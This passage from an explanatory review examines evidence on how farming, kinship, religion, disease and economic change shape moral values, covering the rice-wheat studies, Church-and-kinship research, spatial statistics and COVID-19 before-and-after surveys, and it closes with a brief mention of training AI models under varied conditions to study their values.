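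For an independent check, the researchers searched the ethnographic records of 146 societies for strict liability, the rule that people are responsible for harm they cause whether or not they meant it. Among the Suku of Central Africa, for instance, a killer's family owed two slaves for a death, and premeditation made no difference. Of the 38 societies with enough information, strict liability was clearly present in 16, absent in 12 and partial or uncertain in 10. It occurred among foragers, gardeners, herders and intensive farmers, so a rule that seems strange to many Western readers has been common.

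The check gave the kinship theory little support. A rise of one standard deviation in kinship intensity was associated with 40 percent higher odds of strict liability, but the confidence interval ran from 34 percent lower odds to odds more than three times as high. The data were also poor. Two coders initially agreed on only 64 percent of societies, and most of the cases concerned killings, which people may treat differently from theft. Ethnographers of societies with intensive kinship were also more likely to record anything about liability, which could create a false association or hide a real one.

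### Tests compared with questionnaires

Questionnaires work badly in many of these places. Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues, in *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, point out that numerical scales are hard for people who can't read or count, and that some languages, including that of the Tsimané, have no word for "moral". Some respondents can't make sense of a question about whether love of one's country is relevant to right and wrong. Games and stories avoid some of these problems, and games also have the advantage that being generous costs the player money.

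Purzycki and colleagues also tested whether what people say about morality is related to what they do. They asked 643 people at eight sites, from Hadza camps to towns in Mauritius, to list what makes someone good or bad. Apart from vague answers such as "good behaviour", the most prominent virtues were generosity, helpfulness and honesty. Many participants also played a game in which they could secretly break the rules to favour someone. Those who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty were slightly more likely to play fair, but religious beliefs predicted fair play better. It was unclear whether the prevalence of these ideas in the community had any effect. Predicting what a society says it values is therefore not enough to predict how its members behave.

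To avoid misunderstandings, Sperber proposes that anthropologists in each society first find out which harms people judge by intent, and then design experiments to suit the place. This would have shown in advance whether a story about theft between strangers made sense on Yasawa. But if the stories differed from place to place, it would be much harder to put the answers on one scale and calculate how much of the variation kinship or markets explain. Barrett's team knew about this trade-off and chose to keep the stories comparable.

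## Natural experiments on farming and kinship

People on Yasawa give less weight to intent than people in Los Angeles when judging the same stories. This comparison can't identify the cause, because Yasawa has more intensive kinship but also differs from Los Angeles in wealth, schooling, religion and language. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers look for natural experiments, which are historical events that exposed similar people to different conditions almost at random.

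### What near-random exposure adds

Suppose that villagers who grow rice favour their friends more than villagers who grow wheat. The gap between the two averages has three parts:

gap = effect of the crop + differences the people brought with them + other differences between the villages

Researchers who compare countries observe only the total moral difference, which combines the effect of the crop, differences between the people who live in each place, and other differences between the places. If officials assign enough people to two villages without regard to their character, the average difference between the people should be close to zero. Other differences between the villages can remain, because one might have a worse school or a corrupt headman. To separate these from the effect of the crop, researchers have to find villages that are alike in everything but the crop, or compare many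 villages of each kind.

A condition can have a real effect and still explain little of the variance. If a share p of the population experiences it, and it moves their values by d standard deviations, then

R² = p(1 − p)d² ÷ (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

If half the population grew up with a condition that raises loyalty by one standard deviation, the condition explains 20 percent of the variation in loyalty (R²). If only 1 percent grew up with it, R² is 1 percent, although the effect on each of them is just as large. An effect of 0.4 standard deviations gives an R² of less than 4 percent even when half the population grew up with the condition. A good natural experiment measures the size of the effect (d), but predicting values also requires knowing how common the condition is.

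### Rice and wheat in China

The research on rice began as an ordinary comparison of regions. Talhelm, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice versus wheat agriculture*, tested 1,162 Han Chinese at six sites, some in the wheat-growing north and some in the rice-growing south. They used three tasks:

- People draw circles for themselves and their friends, and researchers measure how much larger they draw themselves.
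- People imagine a business deal in which a friend or a stranger is honest or lies, and they can pay to reward or punish that person.
- People see a rabbit, a carrot and a cat, for instance, and choose which of the other two goes with the rabbit. Choosing the carrot, which rabbits eat, counts as holistic thinking. Choosing the cat, another animal, counts as analytic thinking.

Live Science reported in *Why East and West Don't See Eye-to-Eye* that northerners scored as more individualistic on every task. In *China Rice Theory Data* (2014), Talhelm describes the differences within China as almost as large as those between East and West.

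In *Do Those Who Cultivate Rice Paddies Think Holistically and Lag Industrially?*, the food historian Laudan (2014) called the theory's starting assumptions dubious. She asked how it would account for Japan when it still relied heavily on root crops, maize in the industrialising United States, and Asian Americans. Maize poses little problem, because Talhelm uses "wheat" as shorthand for dryland crops in general, including maize, barley and potatoes. Asian Americans test how long the effect of rice lasts after people stop farming it, which is a separate question from whether the effect exists. The question about Japan is harder to answer, because the theory doesn't specify how many generations of rice farming a culture needs.

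More fundamentally, northern and southern China differ in much besides their crops. The south is warmer and has more family clans and a different political history. The regions also differ genetically, which *Relationship between rice farming and polygenic scores* examines. Talhelm and colleagues also compared neighbouring counties along the border between the two regions and found differences just as large, so climate is an unlikely explanation, though families in those counties did not get their crops at random either.

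### Two state farms in Ningxia

Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, studied people who were assigned to farm rice or wheat more or less at random. In the 1950s the Chinese government set up two state farms 56 kilometres apart in Ningxia, in the dry north-west. The farms have nearly the same temperature, rainfall and area, but most of the Qukou farm lies 50 to 100 metres above the Yellow River, too high to irrigate cheaply, so it grows wheat. Lianhu is on lower ground and grows rice. Before then, Lianhu was an uninhabited wetland with 72 lakes and Qukou was mostly unfarmed desert soil, so neither farm took over an existing village culture.

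The government sent ordinary citizens, army veterans and urban youth to the farms, and *What happened when China randomly assigned people to farm rice or wheat* explains that their preferences had little influence on where they went. Officials didn't match people to crops they knew. When the rice-growing province of Zhejiang sent young people to Ningxia in 1960, almost equal numbers went to each farm. Of the 234 farmers whom Talhelm and Dong tested in 2017, only one was born in a province that mainly grows rice. The two farms belonged to the same state body and moved from collective to individual profits within months of each other.

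The farmers did the same three tasks, plus a version of the drawing task about family, because some of them had trouble thinking of friends. The last column shows the squared correlation between living on the rice farm and the score, adjusted for age, sex, income, religion and mothers' education.

| Outcome | Rice farmers compared with wheat farmers | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing oneself larger than family | Less | 3.2% |
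| Drawing oneself larger than friends | No clear difference | 0.5% |
| Treating a friend better than a stranger | More | 3.2% |
| Holistic thinking | More | 2.3% |

By comparison, a farmer's age explained about 19 percent of the variance in holistic thinking. The rice effects look larger when compared with differences between whole societies. Rice farmers favoured friends over strangers by $24 more than wheat farmers did, about half the $50 difference between Singaporeans and Americans in earlier research. The difference in holistic thinking between the rice and wheat farmers was 28 percent of the difference between northern and southern China. Talhelm and Dong suggest that clans and other institutions in the south have widened the north-south difference over many generations.

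Only the business deal clearly measures a moral value. The circle sizes and the choices between carrots and cats have no obvious moral meaning. The business deal tests whether people think a lie deserves less punishment when a friend tells it than when a stranger does, which resembles the dilemma about lying in court. The largest difference was that rice farmers punished the stranger more harshly. Rice farming may therefore have made people harder on strangers more than it made them kinder to friends. None of the tasks measured purity, respect for authority or the weight people give to intent.

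The evidence also has statistical weaknesses. Talhelm and Dong did not register their predictions in advance, and they recruited farmers through local leaders instead of drawing a random sample. Without adjustment for the farmers' backgrounds, the difference in holistic thinking nearly disappears (r = 0.04).

A more serious problem is that there are only two farms. The near-random assignment makes it unlikely that more loyal people were sent to Lianhu, but anything else that happened at only one farm could also have affected values. If 3 percent of the variance in favouring friends lay between villages that grow the same crop, because of their leaders, schools or local quarrels, two such villages would differ by at least as much as these farms about one time in five. The farms differ in the direction the theory predicts on several tasks, which strengthens the evidence, but a second pair of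 farms would add much more than another thousand farmers from the same pair.

Talhelm and Dong also tested whether growing rice affects people directly. Since 2000, water shortages have forced the rice farm to move about a third of its farmers to dryland crops each year, in rotation. The share of land that a farmer had planted with rice that season did not predict any of the outcomes, but living on the rice farm still did. They conclude that people absorb the habits of a rice-farming community and keep them when they plant something else. This is plausible and fits earlier findings of rice-wheat differences among students and Starbucks customers who have never farmed. But the result would be the same if some other feature of the Lianhu farm caused the differences.

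### The Church and cousin marriage across countries

Research on kinship covers far more places, but none of it has an assignment as close to random as the one in Ningxia. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory that the medieval Western Church broke up Europe's kin groups. The Church banned marriage between relatives, eventually including sixth cousins. It also ended legal adoption and polygamy, which left many family lines without heirs, and often required newly married couples to set up their own households.

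For each country, the researchers calculated how long the population's ancestors had lived under the Western or Eastern Church by 1500, allowing for later migration. They measured kinship with an index of customs recorded around 1900 and with twentieth-century rates of cousin marriage. The table shows the six of their outcomes closest to morality, with the square of each published rank correlation. Each square is roughly the share of variation in countries' rankings that the measure predicts, without controlling for other factors.

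| Outcome | Countries (at most) | Western Church exposure | Kinship index | Cousin marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to lie in court for a reckless friend | 43 | 48% | 7% | 40% |
| Claiming high rolls in a dice game for money | 23 | 48% | 40% | 37% |
| Unpaid parking tickets of diplomats in New York | 149 | 22% | 15% | 11% |
| Voluntary blood donation | 169 | 30% | 16% | 32% |
| Trust in outsiders relative to one's own group | 77 | 32% | 16% | 26% |
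| Importance of teaching children obedience | 109 | 17% | 6% | 21% |

Several of these measures record behaviour, which is an advantage over questionnaires. Immunity let the diplomats ignore parking fines, so their tickets show how they behaved without the threat of legal punishment. But blood donation also depends on how a country organises its blood supply, and diplomats whose government disciplines them will get fewer tickets regardless of their own views on parking rules.

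As the theory predicts, exposure to the Western Church correlated more strongly than exposure to the Eastern Church with a scale that combines 17 outcomes (0.63 versus 0.31). The associations with the Eastern Church disappeared once Schulz and colleagues controlled for four features of geography. This is evidence against Christianity in general as the explanation, but it is weaker than it seems, because few countries were exposed to the Eastern Church and they have much else in common, including, for many, decades of communist rule.

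### Within Europe and among the children of immigrants

Comparisons within countries remove differences in national wealth, law and government. Schulz and colleagues dated the spread of bishoprics across 440 regions in 36 European countries and compared over 200,000 survey respondents with others in the same country. People from regions with a longer Church history valued independence more and obedience less, and were more likely to say that most people are trustworthy and fair. An extra thousand years of Church history was associated with a difference of only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

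The published effects explain a very small share of individual differences. The regional records run from 550 to 1500, so no region could have much more than 950 years of exposure. Even if half of all respondents came from regions with the maximum exposure and the other half from regions with none, the largest published effect would explain about 0.7 percent of the variance.

The pattern is again stronger in averages for whole places. Across 92 Italian provinces, the rate of cousin marriage alone explains about a third of the variation in blood donations. A province with twice another's rate collects about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 people, and the average is 28. The association remains after accounting for the old kingdoms of Naples and Sicily, so it isn't just a difference between north and south.

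People in all these places still live where their ancestors' customs took shape, so their values could be a response to local schools, employers or courts. Migration separates ancestral customs from local institutions. For example, two women born and educated in Sweden live under the same laws and use the same hospitals, even if one has parents from a country where cousin marriage is common and the other has parents from a country where it is rare. If ancestral kinship still predicts their values, something must have reached them through their families or communities.

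Schulz and colleagues made this comparison for adult children of immigrants across Europe. A one standard deviation increase in kinship intensity in the mother's country was associated with differences of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations on the four survey measures, which corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.6 to 1.4 percent. An extra 500 years of Church exposure was associated with differences of 0.08 to about 0.15 standard deviations.

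These figures give a rough idea of how much of the difference persists when people move to new surroundings. Between countries, the same 500 years were associated with differences of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations of country averages in outcomes such as attachment to tradition. If 12 percent of individual variance lies between countries, that is about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations on the scale of individuals. The difference among children of immigrants is roughly a third as large. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the outcomes aren't identical and people who emigrate may already be less traditional than those who stay.

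The method shows that values are passed on, but it doesn't separate the effect of kinship from that of other features of the parents' country. Parents also bring a religion, a level of education and perhaps memories of war. Schulz and colleagues partly addressed this by using the language people spoke at home to compare ethnic groups from the same country of origin. Groups with more intensive ancestral kinship still differed in the predicted direction.

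*Ancestral Kinship and the Origins of Ideology* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2023) used the same European survey to study more plainly moral attitudes. The sample included roughly 30,000 children of immigrants from over 180 countries. The study scored ancestral kinship by whether people traditionally lived in extended families, moved in with one spouse's relatives after marriage, traced descent through one line and organised their communities by clan.

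People whose ancestors had the tightest kinship were 0.15 points more opposed to gay men and lesbians living as they wish, on a scale from 0 to 1, than people whose ancestors had the loosest. They were also 0.12 points more likely to agree that men have a greater right to scarce jobs. The first gap is about as large as the one between the oldest and youngest respondents. However, few people are at the extremes, so kinship explains only about 1.7 percent of the variance in the first attitude and 1 percent in the second. When the researchers also accounted for respondents' own religion and education, the gaps fell to 0.07 and 0.04. These smaller gaps may understate the link with kinship, because families also pass on religion.

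Kinship predicted moral views about sex and gender but did not consistently predict attitudes to welfare or inequality. Similarly, in the comparison of countries, disease predicted purity and authority better than fairness.

A second analysis by Fasching and Lelkes compared 103 ethnic groups within 30 countries, mostly people who had not migrated. Views on homosexuality and abortion differed by 0.06 points between the tightest and loosest kinship. A third analysis compared national laws and found that ancestral kinship correlated at 0.59 with laws against gay and transgender people. The same index thus explains 35 percent of the variation in laws between countries but less than 2 percent of the variation in attitudes between individuals. Fasching and Lelkes advise taking causal claims "with a grain of salt", since something closely correlated with kinship could produce all three results.

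### Did the Church change the family?

Even if kinship affects values, the Church may not have changed kinship. Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, review Joseph Henrich's book-length version of the theory and question whether the Church's rules came first. Bishops may have condemned customs that people were already giving up, or the rules and customs may have changed together. Reconstructions from languages and genes suggest that monogamy was common in Europe from at least the Neolithic, thousands of years before the Church existed.

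Schulz and colleagues, who include Henrich, believe that most European populations had clans, cousin marriage and polygyny before the Church intervened. The two sides can't easily settle this, because Roman written records describe mainly rich and powerful men. Henrich's book relies on letters and decrees, such as Pope Gregory I's letter of about 600 against first-cousin marriage. These documents show what Church leaders wanted, and a ban suggests that some people were still doing what it prohibited. The documents don't show how many people were doing it, or how many stopped.

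Markets are another possible cause of the weakening of kin ties in Europe. In present-day societies, these ties often weaken when people start earning wages and moving for work. Henrich argues that Europe's kin ties weakened before impersonal markets arose. If that is correct, markets can't have started the change, though they may have kept it going.

Passmore and Watts also criticise the measure of Church exposure. It counts only the years in which a Christian ruler had put the marriage rules into effect, so it partly measures kinship law. Rulers may have accepted the rules more readily where kin groups were already weak, in which case weak kinship would have led to higher measured exposure, rather than the reverse.

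Passmore and Watts reanalyzed data from 148 nations to test whether shared ancestry could explain the link between Western Church exposure and kinship. Before they corrected for how closely the nations' languages are related, each century under the Church was associated with a kinship index 0.23 standard deviations lower. After the correction, the figure was 0.06, with a 95 percent interval from 0.01 to 0.10. Because variance explained depends on the square of the effect, this would reduce the share of variation in kinship explained by Church exposure from 40 percent to about 3 percent. The correction could be too strong, because the Church spread largely among peoples with related languages, and Passmore and Watts describe their language tree as coarse.

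In the same reanalysis, without the correction for ancestry, a century under the Eastern Church was associated with a kinship index 0.19 standard deviations lower, nearly the same as for the Western Church. This fits the theory poorly. If both churches are associated with weaker kinship but only the Western one is clearly associated with individualistic values, kinship can't be the whole explanation for the difference in values. The Eastern estimate is imprecise, though, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.30.

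Schulz and colleagues concede that history supplied no decisive natural experiment, but they tested many rival explanations. Within Europe, they controlled for Roman roads, medieval universities and monasteries, and population density in the year 500. The coefficients for Church exposure had the predicted sign in all 40 models and were statistically significant in 34. The pattern also held when the sample was limited to formerly socialist countries. Perhaps the most useful check left out immigrants whose ancestral countries had 120 years or more under the Church's marriage rules. Among the remaining immigrants, kinship intensity had effects of similar size, though the estimates were less precise. The link between kinship and values therefore doesn't depend on the disputed history of the Church.

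The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes raises a different objection in a commentary published with Henrich's *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022). He argues that ideas such as trust and fairness come from a particular Western tradition, which makes them hard to compare across cultures, and that Henrich's book hardly discusses slavery and colonialism. The omission most weakens the book's account of why the West became rich, but it could also matter for values, since people whose ancestors suffered slave raids or colonial rule may have good reason to distrust outsiders, whatever their marriage customs.

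### When geography produces the pattern

Research on ploughs follows the same logic as research on the Church. The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn argued that ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so men took over the fieldwork in societies that used the plough. In their account, women worked at home, and the belief that they belong there lasted after the plough fell out of use. Soil and climate largely determined which crops people grew and whether a plough was useful, which makes the theory attractive, but they also affected much else.

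Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, warn that this kind of research often finds strong links by chance. One reason is that neighbouring places are not independent of each other. Another is that many things change gradually across a continent, so any two of them are likely to be correlated.

To show the effect of non-independence alone, Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical" and a "modern" score. The two scores were unrelated, but each varied smoothly from place to place. An ordinary test found a significant link in 38 percent of these simulated datasets instead of the expected 5 percent, and in 8 percent the link was twice as strong as the usual threshold requires.

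They then re-examined one leading result from each of 30 published studies. First they added simple controls for location, which for worldwide studies were distance from the equator and world region. Then they replaced the historical variable with artificial numbers with a similar geographical pattern, and counted how often these placebos predicted the outcome as well as the real variable did. The table gives the probability of a link at least as strong as the published one if history had no effect. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

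| Historical cause and modern outcome | As published | With location controls | Placebo check with location controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable climate and attachment to tradition (Giuliano and Nunn) | 0.011 | 0.280 | 0.292 |
| Plough use and gender roles (Alesina and colleagues) | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| Kinship (Schulz) | below 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.062 |
| Kinship (Enke) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.013 |
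| Slave trade and mistrust in Africa (Nunn) | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.003 |

The finding that societies with stable climates are more attached to tradition holds up poorly. The evidence on ploughs becomes borderline, with a p-value of 0.045. In a sample of 150 countries, that means plough use explains roughly 3 percent of the variance left after the controls.

Enke's result on kinship holds up better, but his statistical method gave a significant effect for 27 percent of the placebos, when it should have done so for only about 5 percent. When Conley and Kelly applied their stricter method to all 30 studies, only two remained significant at the 5 percent level and two more at the 10 percent level.

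Conley and Kelly say that they have not disproved anything. They tested a single regression from each study, and a real effect can fail such a test. Controlling for region may also hide a real effect of the Church, since the regions with the longest exposure to it are all in Western Europe. Their criticism applies less to the farms in Ningxia, which are too close together for continental trends to matter. It does apply to studies of immigrants, because the parents' countries of origin form the same geographic patterns as in any other comparison of countries.

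These patterns are useful to someone who only wants to predict. In Schulz's regression, simple measures of location explained 58 percent of the variance in the modern outcome without any measure of kinship. They also explained 65 percent of the variance in the historical variable, so it is hard to tell how much kinship adds.

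## How values change when conditions change

Following one society over time helps separate the effect of a living condition from the effects of location and ancestry, because a country stays where it is and keeps most of its ancestry while its wealth, diseases and jobs change. If its fixed features add the same amount to its score every year, they cancel out when researchers subtract an earlier score from a later one:

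change in value = effect of the condition × change in the condition + effect of everything else that changed

Americans got antibiotics, mass high schooling, contraceptive pills and television within a few decades of the twentieth century. Any of these could have changed their values, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

### Trends that rise and fall together

Michael Varnum and Igor Grossmann compared gender inequality in the United States with the prevalence of infectious disease from 1951 to 2013. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), they measured inequality by the number of women in Congress, the pay gap, the use of male and female pronouns in books, and the share of poll respondents who preferred a male boss. Inequality and disease fell together, with a correlation of 0.77.

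Two time series that both move steadily in one direction will correlate even if they are unrelated. In *No evidence for an association between gender equality and pathogen prevalence*, Koplenig and Wolfer (2022) replaced disease with other things that changed over the same period. American gender inequality correlated with Swiss working hours at 0.92 and with the decline in monitored wildlife populations at 0.99. Of 32,075 real-world series, more than 82 percent correlated significantly with American gender inequality.

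A simple remedy is to correlate year-to-year changes instead of levels. If disease has an immediate effect, inequality should fall fastest in the years when disease does. This removed nearly all the false correlations, and the correlation between disease and inequality became −0.22, which is not statistically significant and is the opposite sign from what the theory predicts.

The result removes the evidence for the theory but is not strong evidence against it. If childhood infections shape adult values, a drop in disease in 1955 would affect adults from the 1970s onwards, and a comparison of same-year changes would miss the effect. The timing of the decline is more informative than the trend. Brown and colleagues show that American deaths from major infections had reached an exceptionally low level by about 1980. If people respond to the disease around them, the decline's effect on their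 values should have been largely over by then. Any later change would have to come from another cause or from the gradual replacement of generations who grew up with more disease.

The same problem affects the claim by Wormley's team in The Conversation that American norms loosened over the past century as disease declined. Much of the evidence for the loosening comes from Joshua Conrad Jackson, Michele Gelfand and two colleagues, who built an index of tightness from the words in published books. The University of Maryland's *The Loosening of America* reports that they concluded the country is considerably looser than it was 200 years ago.

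To validate the cultural tightness index, its creators compared it with five other series, including religiosity, execution rates and swearing on television. In *Both the validity of the cultural tightness index...* (2022), Koplenig and Wolfer found that only one of the five was significantly related to the index once they modelled the trends properly. The index correlated about as strongly with landline telephones as with the five series, with a median correlation of −0.96 across countries and regions. Koplenig and Wolfer take no position on whether American norms really loosened.

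### Which change came first

Researchers can also deal with shared trends by asking which change came first. *Social Structure, Infectious Diseases, Disasters, Secularism, and Cultural Change in America*, by Grossmann and Varnum, tracked eight signs of individualism in the United States, including unusual baby names, individualist themes in books, divorce, small families and living alone. All eight increased over the twentieth century. Disease fell as individualism rose, as parasite-stress theory predicts, but individualism was higher when disasters were more frequent, contrary to theories of threat.

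When the researchers tested whether earlier changes in each condition predicted later changes in individualism, only socioeconomic structure had a robust effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Increasing Individualism in US Linked with Rise of White-Collar Jobs* quotes Grossmann as saying that this tentatively suggests a causal relationship. This order of changes is better evidence of causation than a shared trend, though some third change could have affected jobs first and families later. Several of the signs of individualism also depend directly on money, since people with better-paid jobs can afford to live alone or divorce, whatever they think of duty to their relatives.

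*Global Increases in Individualism*, by Henri Santos, Varnum and Grossmann, found a similar pattern in 51 years of data from 78 countries, with individualism rising in most of them. An article from the Association for Psychological Science puts the increase at roughly 12 percent since 1960. The increase was related mainly to economic development, and less to disease and disasters. Medical Xpress' *Individualistic practices and values increasing* (2017) reports that China was an exception, because individualist values declined there while the economy grew.

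*Multi-level modelling of time-series cross-sectional data reveals the dynamic interaction between ecological threats and democratic development* used data from many countries over many years to compare differences between countries with changes within them. A country with 10 percent less disease than another was about 3.6 percent more democratic, but when disease in a country fell 10 percent below its usual level, democracy there rose by only about 0.3 percent. A forecast of how a vaccination campaign would affect democracy would therefore be about ten times too large if it were based on differences between countries, at least in the short run. Democracy isn't a moral value, but the same mistake is possible with any outcome that researchers have mostly compared between countries.

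### Everyday norms after twenty years

Word counts and divorce rates are indirect measures of what people think is right. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate, on a six-point scale, how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of ten situations. This gives 150 norms, such as those for laughing in a library or kissing on a bus.

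They also measured what they call individualistic morality, the priority people give to care, fairness and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. Participants had to choose between these two sets of values, for example between causing someone pain and being disloyal to their kin. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden.

Each additional point on the measure of individualistic morality was associated with ratings 0.28 points more permissive, so the model predicts a gap of about 0.9 points between Ethiopia and Sweden. Converting the test statistic to an R², as in earlier sections, suggests that individualistic morality explains about 57 percent of the variation between societies in overall permissiveness. It explains less than 2 percent of the variation among individual ratings, which depends mostly on the behaviour, the situation and the person.

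More individualistic societies were more permissive, especially of behaviour that people consider vulgar, but they were relatively stricter about behaviour that people consider inconsiderate. These patterns remained after controlling for GDP per person and after correcting for geographic and linguistic proximity. The results show that one set of values predicts another, but they don't explain what makes a society individualistic.

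For 22 of the societies, Eriksson and colleagues could compare ratings of 12 behaviours with those Gelfand's team collected in 2000–2003 for the 33-nation study of tightness. The table gives the average change on the six-point scale.

| Behaviour | Average change in acceptability | Societies where it became more acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
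| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Singing, bargaining, talking | about 0 | 41–45% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36% |
| Laughing | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Overall, norms became more permissive by only 0.03 points, about a thirtieth of the predicted gap between Ethiopia and Sweden. Eriksson and colleagues based their predictions on modernisation theory, the idea that economic development makes people care more about liberty and harm and less about tradition and purity. As they expected, norms against inconsiderate behaviour became stricter. But norms against vulgar behaviour also became stricter, although they had expected declining concern with purity to relax them.

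They suggest that people may now object to vulgarity because it offends others, not because it is impure. This is possible, but they give cursing as an example of a vulgar behaviour that became less acceptable, and its average rating rose slightly. With only 12 behaviours, the result for vulgarity may depend heavily on flirting, which could have become less acceptable for reasons specific to flirting.

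The changes were much the same in nearly every society, so they are hard to explain by conditions that improved in some countries and worsened in others. A cause that reached all of them is more likely, such as worldwide economic growth, shared media or, in the case of headphones, the smartphone.

### Convergence or divergence

If development changes every society's values in the same direction, poorer countries should come to resemble richer ones as they catch up. Early modernisation theorists predicted that industry and global trade would spread the liberal, individualist values of Western democracies. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart later argued that prosperity and security would spread these values, but that trade alone wouldn't. Others expected no convergence. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt proposed that countries would modernise along separate paths, and the political scientist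 Samuel Huntington predicted that old religious and civilisational divisions would return.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested these predictions in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first and last surveys, the standard deviation of country averages grew by 141 percent for views on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 percent for views on euthanasia and 42 percent for the importance of teaching children obedience. In Australia, the share of people who chose obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent.

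Different countries took part in different years, which could create a false trend. But when Jackson and Medvedev used the same 33 countries throughout, values still diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s. They found no significant further change in the 2010s, so the divergence may be slowing.

These results count against Greenfield's suggestion that globalisation has reduced the differences between countries. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, so where national averages moved apart, differences between countries should now make up a larger share of the total variation. Attitudes to sexuality and obedience differ more between countries than they did forty years ago, so national conditions could explain more of the variation in them.

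Wealth remained the strongest correlate of which countries share values, but the relationship seems to differ by region. Richer European countries differed more from the rest of the world than poorer ones did, while wealth made no clear difference in Asia or Africa. Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada with Hong Kong. GDP per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both places between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

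But both scores in this example grew by about half, so wealth could have had the same proportional effect in both places. If all countries are on the same path and Western ones started earlier, the gaps would widen and then close as Western countries neared the top of the scale. The slowing divergence fits this idea, but Pakistan's move towards obedience doesn't. Geographic proximity has also become a better predictor of similar values. The standardised association between the two rose from 0.16 in the first survey to 0.35 in the last, which fits Huntington's prediction better than a single path.

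How much the world has changed also depends on whether one counts countries or people. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* (2026) scored support for gender equality from 0 to 100 in 78 countries. Between 1995 and 2022, the average country's score rose from 52.1 to 62.5, but the average adult's score rose only from 52.7 to 55.2. This can happen when populous countries change little, or when less egalitarian countries make up a growing share of the world's adults.

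### COVID-19 as a test

Slow trends are hard to interpret because many other things change at the same time. COVID-19 spread within months, and some researchers had measured people's values shortly before. Parasite-stress theory predicts that a pandemic will make people value loyalty, respect for authority and purity more, and the theory of threat and tightness predicts that norms in general will become stricter.

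*Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys from April to December 2019 with surveys from March to July 2020, covering 30,431 people in 43 countries. The researchers had predicted that tightness would rise, but it fell slightly, by 0.11 standard deviations. The change was significant in only eight countries, and tightness fell in seven of them. It fell most where people were most afraid of the virus. Norms about behavior such as stealing shared resources or wearing headphones at a funeral showed no consistent change.

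Norms about hand washing did become stricter. On average, people thought that 4.50 of six situations called for hand washing, up from 4.07. People therefore adjusted the rule that directly protected them without becoming stricter in general.

Andrighetto and colleagues think it is more likely that culture changes slowly than that the theory is wrong. They also suggest that an invisible threat may have different effects from an earthquake or a war. The simulations by Roos and colleagues count against slow change, because norms in them tightened quickly when danger appeared. But slow change fits how stable tightness has been. Countries' tightness scores from 2000–2003 correlated at 0.88 with their scores in mid-2020, so the earlier scores explain about 77 percent of the variance between countries in the later ones. Wormley's nine conditions explain far less of the variance in the average cultural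 outcome.

Moral foundations were just as stable. In *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic...*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 237 Americans before and after COVID-19 arrived, and no moral concern changed detectably. Purity, which should respond most to disease, rose by at most about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while liberals and conservatives differed by 1.07 points.

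Other before-and-after studies that Vartanova and colleagues review found small shifts in the predicted direction. Right-wing authoritarianism, a mix of obedience, conventionality and hostility to rule-breakers, rose by about 0.15 standard deviations in Poland and 0.05 in Britain. Even the Polish change would explain less than 1 percent of the variance in a sample split evenly between the two periods.

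Surveys of Schwartz's values give mixed results. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Hannes, Schiffer and von Nitzsch, 2024) describes Australian research in which order and stability became more important, especially to people who feared the virus. This is probably the best support for the theories. But in the paper's own data on German students, most values returned to earlier levels within two years, and the only lasting change was that freedom and independence became more important. *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19* (Potocan and Nedelko, 2023) found that all four groups of values became less important to 85 Slovenian students during lockdown, and that conservation values then returned close to their old level. In *Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese*, tradition, security and conformity were no more important in 2022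 than in 2018, though self-direction had become less important.

Lockdowns may explain some of these differences. The pandemic brought isolation, unemployment and new government powers along with disease. Students confined to their parents' homes might value freedom more for reasons unrelated to infection.

Surveys without an earlier measurement can mislead. *Disease and Disapproval* found that Americans who worried more about COVID-19 in spring 2020 also judged wrongdoing more harshly. Worry might have made them harsher, but people who worry easily may have been harsher all along. The second explanation better fits the American before-and-after data, in which even the people who felt most threatened showed no consistent change, and the Dutch panel, in which attitudes to immigrants stayed the same as worry declined.

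None of these studies could detect an effect that takes a generation to appear. War seems to affect people most between the ages of about 7 and 20. If disease works the same way, people who were that age in 2020 should be more attached to their groups in the 2030s than people a little older or younger, and the difference should be largest where the virus killed the most people.

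## Experiments that vary how an AI model is trained

Researchers can train the same AI model twice, changing one part of its training environment the second time, and measure whether its values differ. Nobody can raise the same generation of people twice, once with a lot of disease and once with little.

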